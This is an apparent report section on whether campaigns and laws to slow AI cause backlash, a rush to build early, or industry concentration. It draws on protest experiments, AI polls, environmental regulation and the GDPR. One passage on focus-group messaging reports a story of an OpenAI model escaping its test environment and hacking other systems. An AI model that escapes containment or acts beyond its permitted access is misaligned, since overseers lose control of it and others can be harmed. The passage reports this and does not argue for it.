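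Markus Ostarek and co-authors surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a heavily publicised protest by Just Stop Oil, a group that disrupts traffic to demand an end to new oil and gas projects. Within two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Support for climate policies rose as well. But the survey had no comparison group, because everyone in Britain could see the news, so something else may have caused the rise.

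Two more climate experiments found that people disliked the activists but not their cause. Nylund and colleagues studied 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Joly and co-authors tested mass obstruction, such as road blockades, and found no significant change in support for the protesters' goals.

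| Study | Activists who used the tactics | Moderate group in the same movement | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less support | — | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Less support | More support | No change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Less support | No change | Less support |
| Nylund and colleagues | Worse opinion | — | No change |
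| Joly and co-authors | Worse opinion | — | No significant change |
| Ostarek and co-authors | — | More support | More support, but no comparison group |

People can dislike activists and still agree with them. Someone can be furious about a blocked road and still want a carbon tax, or can donate to Friends of the Earth partly because it doesn't block roads. The studies differ on whether some of the dislike spreads to the cause.

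Part of the disagreement may come from sample size. If Nylund and colleagues split their 511 British participants into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more. The French experiment, with perhaps 1,600 people for each version, could detect differences of about 0.1. So disruptive protest may do a cause a small amount of harm that the smaller studies missed. The French experiment is also evidence against the radical flank effect, because its sample was large enough to show a gain of 0.14 if there had been one.

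James Ozden makes a different objection to *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg et al., 2020). Every participant in an experiment reads about the protest, but in real life a quiet march gets little coverage and a blockade gets a lot. If a march wins over 2% of the million people who hear about it and a blockade wins over 0.5% of ten million, the march gains 20,000 supporters and the blockade gains 50,000. But the extra coverage helps only if the blockade persuades more people than it puts off. If it loses 0.5% of its audience instead, the cause loses 50,000 supporters. Experiments can therefore underestimate the size of a protest's effect, but we can't infer from Ozden's argument whether that effect helps or hurts the cause.

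### Polite campaigns with radical demands

Most of the AI campaigns described so far have used letters, signatures and bills, which are very moderate tactics, but their demands are often less moderate. Simpson and colleagues' first experiment is unusually relevant to AI because it varied tactics and demands separately. Some participants read about a group that wanted better conditions on farms, and others about one that wanted to end the human use of animals for food altogether. The radical demand reduced support for the group by about 1.1 standard deviations, around twice as much as the radical tactics did. But it did not significantly change support for the other, moderate group.

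If this carries over to AI, an organisation that wants to ban superintelligence would probably be much less popular than one that wants safety tests. It probably wouldn't make the second organisation more or less popular.

Radical demands may also affect what people do. Espinosa and Treich compared calls for better treatment of animals with calls for a vegan society. Both weakened participants' justifications for eating meat, but the call for a vegan society may also have made them less willing to act for animals. Espinosa and Treich treated this only as a potential backlash, but it is still a reason not to rely on attitude questions alone.

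### Messages about AI

Campaigners for restraint start with most of the public on their side. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

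Support for a ban on local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. This suggests that a company could weaken a popular campaign for a moratorium by accepting some rules. The drop isn't backlash, since nobody turned against restraint.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. If that were true, warnings might weaken support for practical rules. Participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

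The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of AI's present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant. The apparent distraction from present harms therefore looks like noise, though reading a few headlines in one sitting is not the same as reading years of news coverage.

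People can fear catastrophe without supporting regulation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured demand for government action directly in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024, they showed invented political statements about automation and AI to some of their 11,418 participants in the US, Germany and Italy. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

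The gloomy message worked as its author would hope, but getting people to act was harder. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, and only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. For campaigners who want a moratorium, the gap between 43% and 3% is more worrying than any sign of backlash in this experiment.

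Good news about AI seems to weaken support for regulation more than warnings do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta found this in an experiment with 2,142 Americans (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025). People who read positive messages about AI's effects on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology.

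Reactions can also depend on who gives a warning and what evidence they offer. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held separate focus groups for conservative and liberal men and women, and used dials to record their reactions to scripts about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. The catastrophic risks then seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives, and many participants were horrified.

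Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures, such as a shutdown switch, to "more regulation" in general. The focus groups were small and had no control group, and Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the first round shows that a warning can fail because people don't believe it, without turning them against the cause.

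### The argument that China will win

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered US voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told that the US might give up its lead in AI. Opponents of strict rules often argue that the US would lose this lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats.

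These voters do care about the race. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% said US leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups also worried that nothing would make China limit itself if the US did. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, as do many pause advocates. People in China may not see regulation as a handicap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found support for AI regulation highest in China, Britain and the US.

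Forced-choice questions like Change Research's show what people prefer after hearing a one-sentence objection. A better test would randomly assign half the sample to hear the China argument in full, preferably from a politician they trust. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points between Democrats and Republicans on its main safety questions, so the issue isn't very partisan yet. That could change if party leaders took clear, opposing positions, and voters who now support limits might follow their leaders.

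Simpson and colleagues warned that opponents of a movement may try to convince the public that its moderates and radicals are the same, which could change how radical groups affect moderate ones. No one made that argument to participants in their experiments. But in politics, a company that opposes safety testing has a strong incentive to describe supporters of testing as people who want to ban AI.

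### The people who could speed AI up

All of this evidence concerns the general public, and the protest studies that found a loss of support measured it only minutes or weeks later. Election results after green policies and in the 2026 US midterms are better evidence of lasting public reactions, because voting is closer to real political behaviour. But the feared backlash against AI campaigns comes mostly from firms, donors and governments, and a company can spend more on lobbying or data centers without public approval.

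Bishin and colleagues faced a similar puzzle. The media described a strong backlash against gay rights, but surveys found no shift in opinion. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), they tried to reconcile the two with a theory that leaders drive the opposition. Their later book, summarised in *Grassroots America supports LBGTQ rights even when leaders do not*, adds evidence from voting and campaign finance. It concludes that the opposition began with leaders hostile to gay rights, not with an angry public.

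Officials may also react differently from voters to the same argument. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If Sacks is right, a developer could still win looser rules or a government contract with a message that leaves most voters unmoved.

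Winning over the public might make this kind of backlash more likely, because an AI company has much more reason to spend money fighting a campaign that is about to get a law passed than one that everyone ignores.

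## Environmental rules: early rushes, lost votes and organised opposition

Environmental law offers better evidence than surveys do of how firms and property owners react to a limit. A rule often covers one group of power plants, forests or cars and leaves out a similar group, so researchers can compare the two and estimate what would have happened without the rule. Nearly all of this work concerns limits that governments had passed or seemed likely to pass, not open letters or rallies.

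### The green paradox

In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that many climate policies make climate change worse because of how the owners of coal, oil and gas respond to them. An oil company that expects governments to restrict oil in twenty years has a reason to pump more now. The extra oil lowers today's price, people burn more, and emissions rise before the policy has cut any. Sinn called this the green paradox. It is the best-developed theory of anticipatory acceleration.

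Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, set out a simple version. Suppose the world has a fixed stock of oil that costs nothing to extract. Owners can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or sell it later. They will be equally happy to do either only if the price of oil rises each year at the rate of interest, *r*. If a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by *η*%, owners sell this much in year *t*:

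*q*(*t*) = *rηS* × e^(−*rηt*)

Here *S* is the whole stock. In their example, the interest rate is 3% and *η* is 0.59, so owners sell about 1.8% of the remaining oil each year.

Suppose a government announces in 2010 that, from 2050, oil consumption may not exceed 17% of its 2010 level. Without the limit, consumption would have taken until about 2110 to fall that far. Between 2050 and 2110, the limit stops owners from selling about 14% of the original stock. People still burn all the oil eventually, but owners sell most of that 14% before 2050, which raises consumption between 2010 and 2050 by about a fifth.

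In reality, oil is expensive to extract, demand grows and explorers find new fields. The model also applies the limit to everyone, while most climate laws bind one country or region. The model gives a reason to expect a rush, but it is a poor guide to its size.

### A carbon bill that never became law

In June 2009, the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions. The effort collapsed in the Senate the following spring. If the prospect of the bill caused a rush, no later cuts made up for it.

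In *Green expectations*, Lemoine (2017) studied coal futures, contracts that fix a price today for coal delivered later. Their prices rose unusually fast when the Senate effort broke down, as one would expect if the prospect of a law had kept them low. He estimated that the legislative process may have increased emissions by over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 0.2% of the more than 5 billion tons the United States emitted each year at the time.

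Lemoine's test depends on a single event in April 2010. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that week, which makes it hard to separate the bill's effect on energy prices from the spill's. It is also unclear when traders learned that the bill was in trouble. On a prediction market, where people bet on political events, the bill's chances fell by five percentage points on Saturday and five more on Sunday, then recovered by almost five on Monday, the day Lemoine studied.

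Norman and Schlenker used about a year and a half of daily prices from the prediction market, rather than a single day. When the bill's chances rose, oil futures fell, and contracts for delivery further in the future fell most. This is what the green paradox predicts, since a permanent limit should change the whole future path of prices. The effect was stronger on days with major political news, much of which came from committee meetings scheduled weeks in advance. This makes it less likely that the link arose because cheap oil made politicians friendlier to the bill. Oil futures also fell when a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered its government to set stricter emissions limits.

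Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by about 2%, and that the debate alone raised it by about 8 million tonnes, roughly what the world uses in a day. They inferred the 2% figure from price movements, because the bill never passed. They also cite a 2018 study by Merrill, who found that oil and gas firms invested more in wells after climate bills got out of committee in Congress. So a bill can cause a rush before it becomes law, but the rush this one caused seems to have been very small.

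### Power plants with no room to rush

In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law creating the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. The first phase covered 263 generating units, mostly old and dirty ones, and began in January 1995, so coal mines and power companies had four years' warning.

In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) tested the predictions that mines would cut their prices and that power plants would burn more coal and switch to higher-sulphur coal while it was still allowed. They compared the plants in the first phase with other coal plants in the same states, many of which already had to meet federal limits.

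The price of coal for immediate delivery did fall, by about 9% between 1987–89 and 1990–92. This is the weakest of the three results because it only compares prices before and after the announcement, and a recession also began in 1990. But prices fell most for high-sulphur coal, which the programme threatened most.

The first-phase plants as a whole did not burn measurably more coal than the comparison plants. They also bought cleaner coal on the spot market (for immediate delivery) from 1991, four years before the rules required it, perhaps to test different fuels. Plants in states that demanded an approved compliance plan cut the sulphur content of their coal further.

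Plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market did behave as Sinn predicted, increasing their purchases by about 14–17% relative to the other first-phase plants. The others also had an incentive to rush, but most couldn't act on it. They had signed long contracts with mines, so cheaper coal did them little good. Many also ran close to full capacity all the time, and few owners would expand an old plant to exploit four years of cheap fuel.

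### Landowners who cut their trees early

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm an endangered species on private land, and the US government's definition of harm includes damaging its habitat. The rule applies only once the animal lives there. A landowner whose pine forest might attract a protected bird can therefore legally cut the trees down before the bird arrives.

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South. The government's 1985 guidelines required a landowner to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. In a guide for its members, the National Association of Home Builders called keeping land unattractive to protected species the "scorched earth" technique.

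Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, used government records on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina, surveyed in 1984 and 1990. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot and controlled for the age, type and value of its timber. Owners had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the average for the area with the most woodpeckers. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years earlier on average. Lueck and Michael thought a few owners had probably made big changes, as the landowner Ben Cone did when he started cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80.

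They estimated that early cutting removed between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of mature pine, enough in ideal conditions for 25 to 76 colonies. By comparison, the most important woodpecker area in the state had 371 colonies in 1990. But the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and nobody could measure how much forest that saved, so the Act may have helped or harmed the woodpecker overall.

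The estimate has weaknesses too. Woodpeckers don't settle at random, and land near them may differ in other ways that make owners more likely to sell timber. Colonies within five miles should have worried owners most, but their effect was not statistically significant. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of those plots may already have been under restrictions that prevented cutting. Daowei Zhang's separate study, *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpeckers were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut (remove every tree).

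Lueck and Michael (2004) later found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the area that an owner had to protect. From 1995, it also promised no further restrictions to owners who looked after their existing woodpeckers. These changes may explain the improvement, though the data are not enough to prove it. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the trees, protecting an owl under the Act reduced logging, as the Act's supporters intended.

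The sharpest rush was also in North Carolina. After state regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year.

| Expected limit | Change before it applied | Could people act early? |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland drainage rules, North Carolina, 1999 | 15–20 times a normal year's drainage | Yes, they needed only a ditch |
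| Woodpecker habitat rules, 1984–90 | Cutting about 15% more likely near many colonies | Yes, for owners with mature trees |
| Woodpecker habitat rules, 1990s | Little or none | Yes, but the rules had become less costly |
| Acid Rain Program, first-phase plants overall | No detectable increase in coal | Mostly not |
| Acid Rain Program, plants using the spot market | 14–17% more coal than other first-phase plants | Yes, they could buy cheap coal |
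| 2009–10 carbon bill, coal | About 0.2% of a year's US emissions | Partly, by storing coal |
| 2009–10 carbon bill, oil | About one extra day of world consumption during the debate | Only slowly, since new wells take time |

People rushed most when they could finish the restricted activity quickly and cheaply, and when the government could not reverse it afterwards.

### Voters who paid for green policies

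A rule can also fail at the next election. To replace coal power, Ontario's Liberal government passed a Green Energy Act in 2009 that paid companies generously for wind power and stopped towns from refusing turbines. Companies chose windy sites wherever a landowner would sign a contract, so a village's politics had little to do with whether it got a turbine.

Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, compared how 6,186 small voting areas voted in the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. All were in districts where companies had proposed or built wind turbines, but only 184 contained a proposed or working turbine. The Liberals' share of the vote fell by about 4 to 5 percentage points more in areas with a proposed turbine, and by 8 to 10 points more in areas with a working one, than in similar areas without turbines. The effect extended about three kilometres from the turbines.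 Because companies might have picked sites for political reasons, Stokes also used wind speed to predict where turbines would go, and found a loss of about 8 points.

These voters blamed the provincial Liberals. The federal Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, lost only a point or two in the same places. The provincial party lost about 6,050 votes in total because of the turbines, probably too few to change the result in any district. But it finished one seat short of a majority, newspapers blamed the turbines, and the government froze the policy in 2012. A small number of angry voters in certain districts had defeated the policy, even though 90% of people in Ontario supported wind energy in their region in a 2010 poll.

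Bourgeois (2020) notes that Ontario closed its last coal power station in 2014, which the International Institute for Sustainable Development called North America's largest single measure to cut greenhouse gases. Doug Ford's government, elected in 2018, scrapped a later scheme that made companies pay for emissions and also the Green Energy Act, but the coal plants stayed closed.

In Milan, the costs fell on particular people rather than particular places. In July 2018 the centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced Area B, a zone that would bar older and more polluting cars from most of the city on weekdays. The right-wing populist party Lega campaigned against it. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,073 Milan car owners in January 2021 for *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*.

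Colantone and colleagues took advantage of an arbitrary line in the rules. European emissions standards run from Euro 0, the dirtiest, to Euro 6, and the ban covered Euro 4 diesel cars but not Euro 4 petrol cars or Euro 5 diesels. They measured the difference between diesel and petrol owners among people with Euro 4 cars, then subtracted the same difference among people with Euro 5 cars. This removes any general difference between diesel and petrol drivers, or between owners of older and newer cars, so what remains should be the effect of the ban.

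The ban raised affected owners' support for Lega by 13.5 percentage points in the European election of May 2019, a large effect given that 24.4% of the sample voted for the party. Their median loss was €3,750, or about 17% of a typical resident's yearly income before tax. The ban on Euro 4 diesels started only in October 2019, so they were reacting to an expected cost. They reported their votes more than a year and a half after the election, and some may have misremembered, but affected and unaffected owners did not show a similar gap in the votes they reported from before the ban.

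The owners had not turned against environmental protection. They were as likely as other drivers to support cutting emissions, and more interested in donating to a local group that campaigns against smog. But they were 36 points more likely to say that governments and big companies should bear more of the responsibility than citizens. Drivers who had received city money to replace their cars did not shift to Lega. This fits the rest of the evidence but does not prove that compensation works, since people had to apply for it and those who did may differ from those who did not. Some may also have received it only after the election.

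Sala's own party did not measurably lose votes among the affected drivers, as most of Lega's gains came from smaller parties and right-wing and populist rivals. The survey could not show whether Sala gained votes from people who liked cleaner air. He won re-election in 2021, and the ban survived.

Besides compensation, benefits that people want to defend can help keep a policy alive. *Self reinforcing and self undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (2020) describes the usual expectation that policies last if they give large benefits to an organised group or spread benefits widely. One of its examples of success was British Columbia's carbon tax, whose revenue at first paid for cuts in other taxes, but the province ended the tax for consumers in April 2025, after 17 years. Ontario's payments to wind and solar companies gave them the kind of concentrated benefit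 that should have helped, but did not create a coalition strong enough to save the policy.

### When opponents organise

A lasting opposition movement needs leaders, money and allies as well as angry voters. In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued that a countermovement is likely to form when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some group, and that group can find political allies.

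In *Countermobilization* (2023), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied government policies rather than movements. He argued that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses on people, go further than the public will accept, or disturb arrangements people are strongly attached to. Political polarisation makes this more likely because each party is ready to take up a grievance against the other. Milan's ban imposed a visible loss on drivers, and Ontario's law took away a right towns were used to having.

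The Sagebrush Rebellion of the late 1970s fits Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions well. In 1976 Congress decided that the federal government would keep most of its western land and manage it with more attention to the environment. Ranchers who grazed cattle there expected new restrictions. In 1979 Nevada passed a law claiming the federal land inside its borders, and several other western states followed. Ronald Reagan called himself a Sagebrush rebel during his 1980 presidential campaign, then put James Watt, a lawyer who had fought federal land rules, in charge of the land.

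Watt pushed to open much more federal land and sea to mining and drilling, so for a while the rebels had an ally who could leave conservationists worse off than before. In reaction, environmental groups gained members quickly and Congress blocked some of his leasing plans. He resigned in 1983. No state got the land, and the 1976 law survived.

The Wise Use movement, which began with a 1988 conference in Nevada, brought together loggers, miners, ranchers, off-road drivers and companies in those industries. It wanted more logging and mining on public land and a weaker Endangered Species Act. In 1995 a Congress friendly to these ideas stopped the government from protecting any new species for about a year. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on damaging habitat that year, and the Act survived. But in 2025 the Trump administration proposed dropping the definition of harm that covers habitat.

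Opponents of climate policy have had more success. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 US organisations that opposed action on climate change, many of them conservative think tanks, with a combined income of about $900 million a year. That total overstates their spending on climate, since most also work on many other issues. In *The Climate Lobby* (2018), he estimated that companies and groups on every side spent over $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel companies, carmakers and utilities greatly outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms. Spending rose when a major climate bill had a real chance of passing, as Meyer and Staggenborg would expect.

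This countermovement helped stop the 2009 bill and probably delayed other laws. It is much harder to argue that the countermovement raised US emissions above what they would have been without climate campaigns, unless it also won extra support for fossil fuels or removed older pollution rules.

The fight over gas connections comes closer to a lasting loss for campaigners. In 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first US city to ban gas pipes in most new buildings, and other cities began to copy it. Gas companies and their allies went to state legislatures instead of fighting city by city. In 2020 Arizona forbade its cities to pass such bans, and by the end of 2023 more than twenty states had similar laws. Congress had already used this tactic, called preemption, against state labelling laws for genetically modified food. A federal appeals court also ruled against Berkeley's ban in 2023,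 and the city agreed to repeal it the next year.

Most of these states had no city with a ban. Their cities lost the power to pass one because of what Berkeley had done, so local campaigners had fewer options than if Berkeley had done nothing. The laws did not obviously increase gas use, because new houses could already have gas, but they removed one way of reducing gas use later.

### Could AI developers rush?

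An early rush depends on spare capacity. Power plants already running at full capacity burned no extra coal, even when it was cheap. An AI developer that already uses every chip it can buy is in a similar position, but it could still move chips from serving customers to training new models, or combine several small experiments into one large run, much as plants on the spot market found cheap coal that others could not use. It could also rent more chips, but if other developers already use them, its rush would slow them down.

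The environmental estimates also suggest how much time a rush might save. Suppose that the computing power a developer uses for training normally doubles every nine months, about the rate at which sales of AI chips have been growing. Using 2% more, the figure for oil if the carbon bill had passed, would put the developer about eight days ahead of schedule. Using 15% more, roughly the effect for spot-market power plants and landowners near many woodpeckers, would put it just under two months ahead. Draining wetlands at 15 times the usual yearly rate corresponds to about three years, but nobody can get 15 times as many chips in a few months. (This assumes that progress keeps pace with computing power, which probably overstates the gain from a brief rush.)

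A second difference from oil is that an AI developer does not own a fixed stock that loses its value once a limit arrives. It needs new chips, buildings and electricity, and investors expect these to earn money for years. If they expect a strict limit soon, some will not pay for the next data center. An expected limit could therefore slow AI down before it takes effect, the opposite of the green paradox. The effect would be weaker if investors thought the limit would be short or easy to avoid.

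How much a rule rewards a rush also depends on its design. A later law can't protect a forest that has been felled or a wetland that has been drained, but it can still restrict how a company uses a model it has already trained. A law that covers only new training would therefore reward a rush much more than one that also covers use. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities grow might also reward a rush, because a developer that jumped ahead before the limits began would start from a higher level. But the Act's 18-month delay would leave developers much less time to build anything new than the four years that power companies had.

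The election results apply less directly to AI. Unlike Milan's ban on voters' cars, a ban on training larger models would not take away anything that most voters own. It would hurt AI companies' employees and shareholders most, along with construction workers and towns that expect money from a data center. In Ontario, the losers lived beside infrastructure that the government had forced on them. Their closest equivalent in AI is people who live near data centers, who mostly want restraint. Ontario is therefore more of a warning to a government that overrides local data center bans than to one that imposes a moratorium.

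Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions are easier to meet in AI than they were for ranchers. The companies with the most to lose are few and rich and already have allies in government, so they could organise quickly once a strict bill looked likely to pass. Supporters of a moratorium would also have trouble building a coalition to keep it in place, because a halt on training raises no money to share out, whereas a carbon tax can pay for tax cuts and a city can compensate drivers.

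## Whether strict rules concentrate an industry

A strict rule may slow an industry less than its supporters hope if compliance costs drive out small companies and strengthen the largest ones, even if nobody evades the rule or rushes to act before it takes effect. This consolidation would speed up AI only if the rules cause it and the surviving companies then develop faster or use their influence to remove other limits. Most of the research covers only whether rules cause consolidation.

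### One audit, two companies

Suppose a new law makes every company in a market spend $5 million a year on audits, and companies normally keep 10% of their revenue as profit.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Profit without the law | $200 million | $4 million |
| Audit as a share of revenue | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| Profit with the law | $195 million | −$1 million |

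The small company closes. If all its customers move to the large company, which earns its usual 10% on them, the large company's profit recovers to $199 million, still $1 million less than without the law. If two such rivals close, its profit reaches $203 million, $3 million more than without the law. So a large company has a selfish reason to want a costly rule only if the profit it gains from rivals closing exceeds its own cost of complying.

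If companies with revenue below, say, $500 million are exempt, the small company keeps its $4 million, and the large one pays for its audits and gets nothing in return. A smaller drawback is that a company that grows past $500 million suddenly loses about a tenth of its profit, so some might stay just below the line or sell themselves to a bigger firm.

### What Europe's privacy law did

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, limits what companies may do with the personal data of people in the European Union. It took effect on 25 May 2018, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

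Most websites use outside vendors to supply advertisements, count visitors or host videos. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made the visitor appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. When the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect that year, sites dropped many vendors but tended to keep the biggest ones, especially those belonging to Google and Facebook.

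| | One week after the law took effect | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

For most vendors, the effect lasted about seven months at most. It might have lasted longer under a stricter regulator, since nobody fined this industry until the end of 2020 and websites may have become less careful once they noticed. Some of the recovery may also be ordinary growth that hid a lasting effect. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, and the law covered so many sites that Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group.

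The cause was also different from the one in the audit example. Websites dropped small vendors, perhaps because a well-known vendor seemed less of a legal risk. The same could happen in AI if a law made hospitals or banks responsible for the models they use. Those buyers might then choose only the largest developers, even if small developers could easily afford to comply.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported much larger effects on phone apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

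The apps that disappeared had few users, so Janssen and colleagues worried more about the apps that were never released. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that the law discouraged future successes along with failures. Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law would reduce app use by about 31% in the long run.

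Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had deleted many of these apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and its store lost 116,654 apps in one day the following March, two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it is hard to see why a European law would eliminate a third of the world's apps.

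This is a strong objection to the figure for disappearing apps. The fall in new apps holds up better, because the number of new apps on Apple's store had also halved by late 2018. But both stores could have been slowing down for another reason, such as a market already full of apps.

### Approval costs and seed companies

Companies that sell genetically modified (GM) seed face stricter rules. They need a government's approval before farmers can plant a crop with a new trait, such as resistance to a weedkiller, and often need approval from countries that import the harvest. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collects more than 70 estimates of the cost of approval, ranging from $73,000 for one trait in one country to $35 million for permission to grow a crop in two countries and import it into five. The estimates also differ in how much of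 the earlier research they count as a cost of regulation.

A 2022 survey of four of the largest developers estimated that bringing a trait to market costs $116 million and takes 16.5 years (AgroPages, *How long and how much?*, 2022). Regulation accounted for 37.6% of the cost, about $44 million, and just over half of the time. These companies wanted simpler rules, so they had a reason to give high estimates. But even much lower costs can keep a product out of small markets. Phillips and Williams calculated that in at least 40 maize-growing countries, a company earning $10 a hectare could not recover its approval costs within ten years.

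The American seed market became much more concentrated over the same period. *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie, 2023) reports that the share of corn seed sales held by companies outside the five leaders fell from 40.5% in 2000–03 to 16.1% in 2016–17, and their share of soybean seed sales fell from 51.8% to 21.9%. Mergers then cut the number of major seed companies from six to four. Approval costs probably contributed. USDA Economic Research Service's *Rising Concentration in Agricultural Input Industries Influences New Farm Technologies* lists spreading these costs across larger markets among the reasons for mergers.

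Patents are a rival explanation for the concentration of the seed industry. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed companies to patent inventions in biotechnology, and in 2001 it confirmed that they could patent new crop varieties. Farmers cannot legally save patented seed to plant the next year, and rival breeders need a licence to use it. A useful gene is worth little without a good variety of corn or soybean to put it in, so companies that owned genes bought companies that owned seeds. Chemical companies had another reason to buy them, because they could sell a weedkiller together with a crop that survives it.

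The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, doubted in *Concentration in Seed Markets* that regulation explained the latest mergers. Approval costs may make the industry more concentrated than it would otherwise be, but they don't easily explain why concentration kept rising. Sales of GM seed had grown strongly, and a bigger market should have let more companies cover the fixed cost of approval. When researchers asked executives at nine seed companies why the industry had consolidated, most named the rising cost of plant breeding research, including those at firms selling vegetable seed, for which GM technology hardly mattered.

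Research costs can concentrate an industry even as it grows, because companies choose how much to spend on research. A bigger market gives the leaders a reason to spend more on outdoing each other, and smaller companies can't keep up. Competition between AI companies over computing power looks a lot like this.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control over the agency that is supposed to regulate it. In arguments about AI, it often means that a company lobbies for rules its rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this on 14 October 2025. He said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he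 said was hurting start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and its own revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year.

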